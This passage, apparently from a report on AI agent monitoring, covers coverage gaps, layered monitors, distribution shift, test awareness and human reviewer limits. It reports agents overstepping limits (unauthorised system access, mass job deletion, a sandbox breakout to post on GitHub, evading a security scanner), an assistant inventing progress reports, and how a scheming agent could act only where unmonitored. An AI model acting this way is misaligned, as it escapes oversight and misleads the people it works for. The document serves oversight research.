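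Researchers still review about 50 trajectories a week, as in Anthropic's earlier risk update. This is a little over 200 a month, close to the audit budget in the running example.

Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, all of which happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests by an outside partner. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation, and that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. If each incident was sampled as a single unit, the chance of reading any of the three was 0.6%. If Anthropic sampled calls independently and each incident contained 200 calls, the chance of reading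 part of at least one was about 70%, although that part might have looked innocent.

Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use happens where it has monitoring, but Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, points out that it gives no percentages. In the formula's terms, Anthropic has published s and made a qualitative claim about h. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the Risk Report in October. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and it listed reduced coverage in some areas among the safeguards' weaknesses.

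In one incident outside those areas, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started a second agent, which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitor had flagged two earlier mass deletions, but people found out about this one from the damage. The company believes the second agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

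Coverage can also lapse without anyone noticing. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting stopped Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse from blocking anything or recording flags in traffic from vendors who supply human feedback, about 133 million exchanges. The absence of flags was therefore no evidence that misuse was absent. This traffic came from people rather than agents, but the same problem could happen to any monitor. Anthropic had kept transcripts and later ran another model over them. That model flagged 62 transcripts that didn't come from authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

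By the end of August, the rates in the table were partly out of date. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use by its frontier models. It acknowledges that the company's earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the others it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. It also ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations but had not compromised any outside system. This is an improvement, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%, and the post gives no new sampling rates.

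### OpenAI's coverage figures

Coverage should be the easiest of the three factors to measure, because a company can divide the number of agent runs its monitor read by the total number of runs without knowing which were harmful. The total is hard to establish, though, because a company can overlook some agents and leave their runs out of both counts. Google DeepMind, which proposes to measure its own monitoring by coverage, detection and response time, has reported that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks. Calculating a coverage rate also requires the total number of tasks the company's agents performed.

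In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, later tested the monitoring system from inside the company. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

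The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since they come from different months. Coverage may have fallen as use of the agents grew, or OpenAI may have counted traffic it had set up for monitoring rather than traffic a monitor read. Either way, the March figure was a poor estimate of coverage in the summer.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the outside researchers also looked beyond coding, and estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a tenth of that eligible traffic went unreviewed, as with Codex, the monitor would have reviewed 68% to 85% of the total. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different traffic. Even with access to internal code, documentation and staff, the researchers could not estimate the eligible share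 to within 15 percentage points.

These estimates describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, when the exercise began. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

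Monitoring all of OpenAI's internal coding would still not have covered the most serious incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI has since widened its coverage. By the end of October, it reported monitoring all internal Codex traffic. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, it reported monitoring every evaluation, every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and every environment with tools. It also reported monitoring most, but not all, of the other workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This information, like the 99.9% figure, comes from OpenAI itself.

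### How misses accumulate across layers

Reading everything with a large model is expensive, so OpenAI's current system starts with cheap checks and applies costlier ones to whatever looks suspicious. NDTV Profit describes four layers:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity, screen the traffic. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
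2. A language model reviews what the probes flag. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent takes up the cases that the reviewer finds suspicious. It can read the agent's available history and run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

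OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs directly to the model reviewer, without screening them with probes first. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. For other traffic, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

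According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described screening similar to OpenAI's, in which probes run first and a language model reviews the doubtful cases. But both systems look for misuse by people, and neither has had to deal with a model whose training might teach it to evade the probes.

Every layer can discard a harmful trajectory, and no later layer can recover it. Suppose that each of the four layers passes on 90% of the harmful trajectories it receives, which sounds good. With the random 5%, the share that gets through the first layer is

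0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 90.5%.

The other three layers reduce this to 90.5% × 0.9³, or about 66%. About a third of the harm never reaches a person, even though each layer misses at most a tenth of what it receives. When traffic skips the probes, 73% of the harm reaches a person, but the company pays for a model to review all of that traffic.

The random 5% contributes less than half a percentage point to the 66%. It is useful because it includes some of the harm that the probes can't detect at all. Without the sample, none of that harm would be sent past the first layer for review. With it, about 3.6% reaches a person. That is a poor catch rate, but a company can learn from the first case it finds and retrain the probes. The sample also lets the company estimate how much the probes miss, which a later section covers.

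Using several layers is worthwhile even though each one misses some real cases, because the layers remove false alarms much faster than they remove real cases. If the probes flag 10% of harmless trajectories, the random sample raises the share passed on to 14.5%. If each later layer then passes on a tenth of the harmless trajectories it receives, 145 in a million reach a person. In the running example, the reviewers could read all of these and would see 66% of the harm, compared with 35% under a single monitor. But this assumes that the layers make mistakes independently. If one model flags a harmless trajectory, the next will often flag it too. When that happens, false alarms fall more slowly and the company has to raise its thresholds again.

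When a company runs several monitors side by side, the share of harm it catches depends on how it combines their flags. If two monitors each catch 80% of the harm independently and the company needs both to flag a trajectory, it catches 64%. If a flag from either is enough, it catches 96%, but it also gets the false alarms of both. If the two monitors miss exactly the same cases, both arrangements catch 80%, the same as one monitor alone. Companies therefore have a reason to show their monitors different material. Diario TI reports that, in one incident involving Claude Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, apparently because the reasoning made the actions look justified. This is only one incident, but a second monitor reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

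OpenAI has adapted its monitoring system for certain outside customers of its most capable models, and it does not routinely send these customers' flagged cases to its own staff. Where the software allows, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. The end-to-end catch rate then depends on what the customer does.

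### Coverage in the running example

Suppose that the company in the running example monitors 90% of its trajectories completely and the other 10% not at all, and that harm is equally common in both. The catch rate of about 35% at the threshold the reviewers can handle then becomes

0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 32%.

The reviewers see 3.2 of the ten harmful trajectories each month instead of 3.5, a small loss compared with the fall from 80% to 35% that the audit budget caused. The example ignores that the company could lower its threshold slightly and regain about one percentage point, because there are fewer candidates for the 200 reviews.

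It stays small only if the unmonitored work is about as safe as the rest. If a is the share of activity that the company monitors, and harm is k times as common in unmonitored trajectories as in monitored ones, the share of harm that the monitor reads is

a / (a + k(1 − a)).

If 90% of activity is monitored and unmonitored trajectories are twice as dangerous as monitored ones, the monitored trajectories contain 82% of the harm and the overall catch rate is about 29%. If unmonitored trajectories are 9 times as dangerous, the monitored ones contain half of the harm and the catch rate is 18%. At 27 times as dangerous, the catch rate is 9%. Monitoring 99.9% of activity gives much better protection, because unmonitored trajectories would then have to be 999 times as dangerous as monitored ones to contain half of the harm.

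k may be below 1 because companies try to monitor the riskiest work first, as Anthropic's sampling rates suggest, and because an agent without tools or access to anything important may hardly need a monitor.

The known incidents mostly suggest that unmonitored activity is riskier than monitored activity. The work that a monitoring system misses tends to be new, improvised or unusual, and it may lack other safeguards too. The agents behind the unmonitored mass deletion, for example, were also running without the usual permission checks. Evaluations are a particular problem because testers deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic considers cybersecurity evaluations unusually likely to produce harmful behaviour, since they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, these evaluations had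 little or no monitoring when the incidents happened.

All of those cases could arise by accident. An agent that intended harm and could tell which of its work was unmonitored would have a reason to wait for that work before acting. For such an agent, k has no upper limit. If it caused harm only in unmonitored work, the catch rate would be zero whether the company monitored 90% or 99.9% of its activity. The outside tests at both companies also found that agents could in principle have reduced the monitoring of their own activity.

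## Differences between test tasks and production work

Even a monitor that reads every trajectory may do worse in production than in the laboratory because the trajectories are different, which statisticians call distribution shift. Four such differences matter for agent monitoring, and laboratory data can correct for only some of them.

| What differs in production | Which rate it moves | Can laboratory data correct for it? |
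|---|---|---|
| Mix of harmless work | False-positive rate | Yes, if the test included every type of work |
| Kinds of harm | Catch rate | Partly, for the kinds in the test |
| Length and context of trajectories | Both | Partly, for the lengths in the test |
| The agent itself | Both | No, the changed agent needs a new test |

The usual correction is reweighting, which recalculates an average using each type's share in production instead of its share in the test.

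### Reweighting a catch rate

Suppose that half of the harmful trajectories in a test delete data and the other half plant bugs in code. The monitor catches 95% of the deletions and 65% of the bugs, so it averages 80%. If bugs make up 90% of real cases, the catch rate in production is

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%.

In general,

catch rate in production = Σ wₖ × cₖ

where wₖ is the share of real harmful trajectories that are of kind k, and cₖ is the catch rate on that kind at the deployed threshold. The same formula works for the false-positive rate, with types of harmless work in place of kinds of harm.

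The result is right only if the test covered every kind of harm that occurs, the company knows the real share of each, and the monitor does as well on real cases of each kind as on the test cases. The last assumption can fail because "planting bugs" covers both bugs that any programmer would notice and bugs that take a week to find. If the researchers' bugs were more obvious than real ones, 65% is too high and reweighting won't fix it. Narrower categories help, but they leave fewer test cases in each.

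A company rarely knows the share of each kind of harm either, for the same reason that it doesn't know the base rate. It can try several plausible mixtures. It can also use the lowest catch rate for any one kind as a lower bound, because an average is never below its lowest component. If the other two assumptions hold, this monitor's catch rate is at least 65% for any mixture of deletions and bugs. It is therefore useful to publish the catch rate for the kind of harm the monitor catches least often.

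Reweighting also increases sampling error. With 100 test cases of each kind, the standard 95% interval around the 80% average runs from 75% to 85%. Around the reweighted 68%, it runs from 60% to 76%, because the estimate now depends almost entirely on the 100 bugs. Testers who suspect that one kind of harm will dominate should devote most of their test cases to that kind.

### Harm that the test left out

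For a kind of harm that isn't in the test, there is no cₖ to put into the formula. The catch rate on it could be anything from 0% to 100%. If such kinds make up a share u of real harm, and the monitor catches a share c of the rest, all that follows is that the overall catch rate lies between

(1 − u) × c and (1 − u) × c + u.

If monitoring catches 80% of harm of the kinds that were tested, and 30% of the harm in production is of other kinds, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how much of the untested harm it catches. The 30% is a guess, since it describes harm that nobody thought to test for.

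OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on had its own instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to block outside access) so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model got around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

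The problem had been hidden because earlier models were not persistent. If every model tested stops at the first obstacle, an evaluation may record no escapes even if its sandbox has a weakness. A monitor that judges single actions can also do well on such models.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the reruns did not always lead to the same misconduct. The reruns also covered kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about and had used to design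 its fixes, so they are better evidence that those failures won't recur than that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one.

To find unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, a company has to search real activity without a fixed list of what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to find points in ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood gets worse and judge whether the assistant caused it. The flagged conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

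The method depends on a user who is present and reacts. An agent working alone overnight has no such user, and successful sabotage might not upset anyone for months. The method is therefore better suited to finding mistakes and bad habits than hidden harm, but it can still identify kinds of failure to include in the next test.

OpenAI also searches for new failures before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent real conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write one instead. Because the situations come from users, they include some that no test author would have thought of. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and found one new type of misalignment, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI says the method would have revealed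 this before release.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the running example, harm occurs in 1 trajectory in 100,000. If every trajectory contains 200 messages and each harmful trajectory contains one harmful message, the rate is 1 message in 20 million, which is below that limit.

### Why thresholds may not carry over

The false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmless work. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary coding and 5.5% of server administration, where agents often handle passwords and delete things for good reasons. If the harmless work in a test is 10% administration and the rest is ordinary coding, the false-positive rate is 1%. If administration makes up 30% in production, the rate is 2%, which would mean 20,000 false alarms a month in the running example instead of 10,000.

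The problem gets worse at strict thresholds, because they depend on the few harmless trajectories that look most suspicious. Under the normal assumption used earlier, if all harmless scores rose by half a standard deviation, a false-positive rate of 1% would rise to 3.4%. A rate of 0.02% would increase sixfold, to 0.12%, so reviewers with time for 200 trajectories would receive about 1,200.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how well thresholds carry over to test cases. It used activation monitors, which read a model's internal activity, like the probes in OpenAI's layered system. After fixing each monitor, Gao used separate harmless cases to choose thresholds that should, with 95% confidence, keep the false-positive rate within 5% or 10%. Gao then ran the monitors once on the test cases.

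The table gives the results for Gao's main activation monitor on four tests. In one, the monitor had to recognise messages about high-stakes situations, and in another it had to predict whether a model would refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an agent finds malicious instructions in a tool's output and may carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, agents work in a web browser, and the monitor had to predict which tasks would fail.

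| Test | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | False-positive rate, 5% limit | Catch rate, 5% limit | False-positive rate, 10% limit | Catch rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

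On AgentDojo, the monitor exceeded the 10% false-alarm limit, with false alarms in 14 of 75 cases. At the 5% limit, it raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 harmful cases. A version that averaged the model's activity over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and one flagged harmless attempt counted as a false alarm, so the rates for a single run would be different. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported because there were only 38.

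### Small samples or a real shift

Chance is unlikely to explain the 18.7% false alarm rate (14 of the 75 test cases). The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores set aside for choosing it. If the test cases came from the same source as those scores, each would have about a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, and about four of the 75 would do so. Both samples are small, so Gao allowed for chance variation in the threshold as well as in the test cases, and calculated that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.17%.

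Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the two sets of cases probably differed. Both came from the same benchmark and used the same agent, but Gao had put different user tasks in each set. The calculation can't show what caused the difference. If a threshold set on one half of a benchmark can fail on the other half, a laboratory threshold could easily fail in production, where more than the tasks will change.

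In the high-stakes test, by contrast, the threshold was stricter than necessary. With only 69 harmless cases, Gao had to set it at the highest of their scores to be confident of keeping the false-positive rate within 5%. The actual rate was 1%, and the monitor missed half of its targets partly because the threshold was so strict. A 5% limit requires at least 59 harmless cases, by the same calculation that gave 15,000 for a limit of 0.02%. ST-WebAgentBench had 23, too few even for the 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms at all, which would make a false-positive rate of zero uninformative.

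More harmless data would have helped with the last two tests, but on AgentDojo it would have helped only if it came from the kinds of tasks the monitor later ran on.

A company that sets its threshold on real traffic can run a similar check every month. In the running example, the threshold is the 200th-highest score of one month. If nothing changes and trajectories are independent, the number of trajectories scoring above it the next month will be between about 160 and 240 in 95% of cases, allowing for chance in both months. A count of 320 would indicate a real change, perhaps a new team using agents for server administration. The company can then raise the threshold to fit its budget, though this would lower the catch rate.

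### Longer trajectories

Production agents may work for hours, and short test tasks provide little evidence of how well a monitor handles the long trajectories that result. *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured the effect of length by artificially extending trajectories from a test involving bank transfers. In contexts above 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), standard monitors gave harmless trajectories higher suspicion scores on average than harmful ones, a problem that changing the alert threshold cannot fix. A two-stage design that first extracted the facts and then judged them restored a clear gap in scores, even above 50,000 tokens.

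Monitors vary widely in how well they handle long trajectories. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had the information they needed for the task, two that were almost perfect on short trajectories did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-trajectory results predicted the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but it didn't describe any single monitor well. A company therefore has to test the monitor it uses at the trajectory lengths it expects.

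*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested existing methods on a related task, finding the step where an agent made its critical mistake. They were right 35–50% of the time on short trajectories and less than 15% of the time on long ones. These figures can't be read as catch rates, because the mistakes were honest errors rather than deliberate harm and picking out one step is harder in a longer trajectory. The task still matters because reviewers often need to know which step was the problem, as well as that something was flagged. Frontier models used as monitors have also missed harmful actions more often in transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens than in shorter ones.

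Testers can reweight catch rates by trajectory length, as they can by kind of harm, if the test includes enough long trajectories. A monitor that catches 85% of harm in short trajectories and 50% in long ones will catch 57% overall if long ones account for 80% of the harm. If the longest test trajectory has 64 turns and real ones have a thousand, any catch rate for the real ones is an extrapolation.

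### Updates to the agent

Activation monitors are particularly sensitive to changes in the agent's model, because they rely on patterns in its activations that training can change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and reran the unchanged monitors. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing resources, reduced the monitors' performance little. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular purpose, lowered their AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the combinations tested.

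The catch rate at a low false-positive rate can fall much further than the AUC. Across all updates, the monitor for high-stakes requests lost a median of 0.014 in AUC but nearly 12 percentage points in catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate. A developer that checked only the AUC after an update would probably not have noticed a problem.

Duan found a repair that adjusts the updated model's activity to line up with the original's and needs no newly labelled examples. It fixed all 111 combinations that needed repair in that part of the study. However, the models were much smaller than the ones companies use as agents, and a fine-tuned copy resembles its original more than a new model generation resembles its predecessor.

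Monitors that read text don't depend on the agent's internal patterns, but they may react to its style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Among real-use transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the judges' scores, and every judge found Claude's transcripts the most natural. This is only indirect evidence, because the judges weren't looking for harm, but it is a reason to recheck a text monitor's false-positive rate when a company replaces its agent with another developer's.

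### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Li and colleagues gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models told the two apart with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model did best. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which nine frontier models reached AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7.

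A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one during a task or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models would recognise tests unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources, which may be easier or harder to recognise as real use than a company's own traffic. Still, OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which look for misbehaviour.

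If a model believes nothing is at stake in a test, the measured catch rate could be too high or too low. The model might misbehave more openly than it would in production, which would make it easier for the monitor to catch. It might also hold back, leaving fewer attempts to measure. Its honest runs may be unusually careful, in which case the test would underestimate the false-positive rate in production.

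Tests built from real work are harder to recognise than traditional tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real production traffic as an evaluation, compared with 5.1% of traffic made by regenerating replies to real conversations and almost all traffic from traditional tests. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, using a language model to simulate the agents' tools. After improvements to this simulation, a model did little better than guessing at telling simulated runs from real ones.

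Researchers can use these realistic settings in a control evaluation, but they still have to add the harmful actions. An agent instructed to sabotage its task has a strong hint that it is being tested, however realistic the code around it. If researchers write the harmful actions into a transcript themselves, the agent's awareness doesn't matter, but the catch rate then depends on how well they imitate an agent.

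### Reasons to expect a similar or better catch rate

Misbehavior can also be easier to catch in production than in tests. Researchers often choose difficult test cases on purpose, and they may instruct the agent to hide what it does. Agents in real use have often been open about their actions. When OpenAI's long-running model got around the security scanner, its reasoning and its comments to the user described what it was doing. A monitor that can catch carefully hidden sabotage in a test should easily catch such open behavior. This argument applies to agents that cut corners to finish a task, but not to deliberate sabotage.

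Production monitors may also have more information. A test monitor often gets one transcript, while the later layers of OpenAI's system can also draw on other records. A company also knows which projects an employee works on, and can use that to tell an authorised deletion from a suspicious one. Extra context helps only if the monitor uses it well, and the results on length suggest that long context can make monitoring worse.

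Some evidence also suggests that the mix of work changes only moderately from one model to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it answer conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies compared with 35.2 in production. They separated the effect of using older conversations from the effect of running the model in an imperfect copy of the production environment, and found that the imperfect copy caused most of the error. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

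That suggests testers should focus more on the tools and surrounding software than on collecting the latest user requests. But the study used chat conversations a few months apart, and it measured how often a model misbehaved rather than how often a monitor caught it. Moving from chatbots to agents that run for days is a much larger change.

### Shift in the running example

At the threshold that fits the company's audit budget, its monitor had a catch rate of about 35%. The threshold was 0.372 standard deviations above the average harmful score. Suppose that production work reduces the separation between harmful and harmless scores by half a standard deviation, because real harm looks slightly more ordinary than the harm in the test. The threshold is then 0.872 standard deviations above the average harmful score, and the catch rate falls to about 19%. With 90% coverage, and harm equally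 common in monitored and unmonitored work, it is

0.9 × 19% ≈ 17%.

The reviewers would see 1.7 of the ten harmful trajectories each month, down from 3.2. The catch rate would fall by the same amount if instead harmless work looked more suspicious and the company raised its threshold to keep the number of flags at 200.

The shift of half a standard deviation is an assumption, and a shift of that size could be hard to notice in laboratory results. It would lower the AUC from 0.987 to 0.970, and the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 80% to 63%. At the stricter threshold the company needs, it would cut the number of catches by nearly half.

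If production is easier than the test and the separation grows by half a standard deviation, the catch rate rises to 55%, or 50% with 90% coverage. A laboratory result of 80% could therefore mean 17% or 50% in this deployment, depending on the direction of a modest shift, and the company can't determine that direction from its laboratory data.

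## Human review of flagged activity

Many control evaluations count a harmful trajectory as caught once the monitor flags it. In a deployment, a reviewer still has to get to the flag, read the trajectory, decide that it shows harm, and stop the agent or limit the damage. Counting a flag as a catch assumes that the reviewer is always available and always right. The end-to-end catch rate avoids this assumption by including, as its last factor, the probability that a reviewer recognises the case in time. There is little direct evidence on what this probability is for AI agents.

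### Waiting in the queue

If each review takes 30 minutes, the 200 monthly reviews in the running example take 100 hours, well over half of one person's working month. Thirty minutes is a short time for a review, since it leaves nine seconds per call in a trajectory of 200 tool calls.

How long a flag waits depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. In the simplest model from queueing theory, flags arrive at random and review times vary around their average. If reviewers can handle μ flags an hour and λ arrive, the average time from flag to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) hours. With half-hour reviews, μ is 2:

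| Flags per hour of reviewing time | Share of capacity used | Average time from flag to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 hours |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours |
| 2.0 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

The running example is in the last row because its threshold produces 200 flags a month and its reviewers can read 200. Reviewers can't make up time lost in quiet spells, so the backlog tends to grow even though arrivals only match capacity. The company does better to raise the threshold until only 160 flags arrive a month. Under the assumptions of the previous section, this lowers the share of harm flagged from 17% to 16%, and the average wait is two and a half hours of reviewing time. The company could instead rank a month's trajectories and read the top 200, but then harm done on the 1st might go unreviewed until the following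 month.

When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them, delays grow quickly. Suppose a reviewer can check 200 flags a month, but harmless work starts to look more suspicious and the monitor produces 1,200. After one month, 1,000 flags are waiting, and a reviewer who takes them in order will reach the newest in five months. Reading the highest-scoring flags first gets blatant cases reviewed sooner, but reviewers will then never get to the lower-scoring ones.

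Agents also work at night and at weekends. If 200 flags a month arrive around the clock, about 18 build up between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, and reading them takes nine hours.

### Why people miss rare targets

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before missing submarines. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) reports an experiment in which people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second for two hours. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, and the watchers had to press a key each time. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

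Mackworth's watchers got worse with time. Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they are fresh. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people made many of these misses by pressing "no" out of habit before they had finished looking. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers in a harder task, searching X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets much more often than common ones.

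The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. For the same reason, a reviewer's score on a test set with many harmful trajectories could be higher than their catch rate in deployment.

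### A shift in what counts as harmful

Signal detection theory separates two sources of error in such a task. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell harmful cases from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling a case harmful. Sensitivity corresponds to a monitor's AUC and the criterion to its threshold, except that nobody can set a person's threshold directly.

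Someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible should say "harmful" only when

P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of cases that are harmful. Take a reviewer whose impressions of harmful and harmless trajectories follow normal distributions two standard deviations apart. If half of the cases are harmful, the right-hand side is 1. The reviewer recognises 84% of the harmful ones and wrongly accuses 16% of the harmless ones. In the running example, about 1.7 of the 200 flagged trajectories are harmful, so the ratio has to exceed 117. The same reviewer now recognises 8% of the harm, without having become any worse at telling the two apart. Saying "harmless" every time would be right more than 99% of the time.

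Missing sabotage does far more harm than reading a harmless log twice, so a company doesn't want its reviewers simply to minimise the number of mistakes. The formula can include this by multiplying the right-hand side by the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If a miss is 117 times as harmful, the reviewer should go back to the original criterion. People also shift their criterion less than the formula suggests. Even when only one search in a hundred had a target, searchers in the 2005 experiment found 70% of the targets.

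Changing a person's criterion on purpose is hard. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that the rarity of targets had shifted people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. Several attempts to move the criterion back failed. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer who stops reading at message 40 will miss the harm at message 68, whatever their criterion.

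### From pictures to transcripts

Reviewing a flagged transcript is quite different from spotting a hammer in a picture. The searchers took seconds over each picture, while reviewers may take half an hour, can search the text, and can ask the employee who started the agent. The monitor may also mark the step that looked wrong. These differences should reduce careless misses. However, an unauthorised deletion is harder to recognise than a hammer, because it looks the same as an authorised one.

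The effect occurs with email as well as pictures. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% contained an attack, and people were worst at detecting attacks at the 1% rate. Transcript reviewers are probably affected too, but no one knows how strongly.

Security analysts probably have the closest existing job to reviewing flagged agent activity. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Most of the false alarms that participants described were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly matched a pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Analysts had to know the organisation to resolve these. The false alarms that agents set off during server administration are also benign triggers.

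Interviews can't show how many real attacks tired analysts miss. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared a group whose alarms were 50% false with a group whose alarms were 86% false. The second group took 40% longer, and its precision was 47% lower, partly because it had more false alarms to misjudge. But the share of real attacks recognised did not differ significantly between the groups. This is mildly encouraging, although 99% of alarms are false in the running example, and a short experiment can't reproduce months of boredom.

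### People judging AI agents

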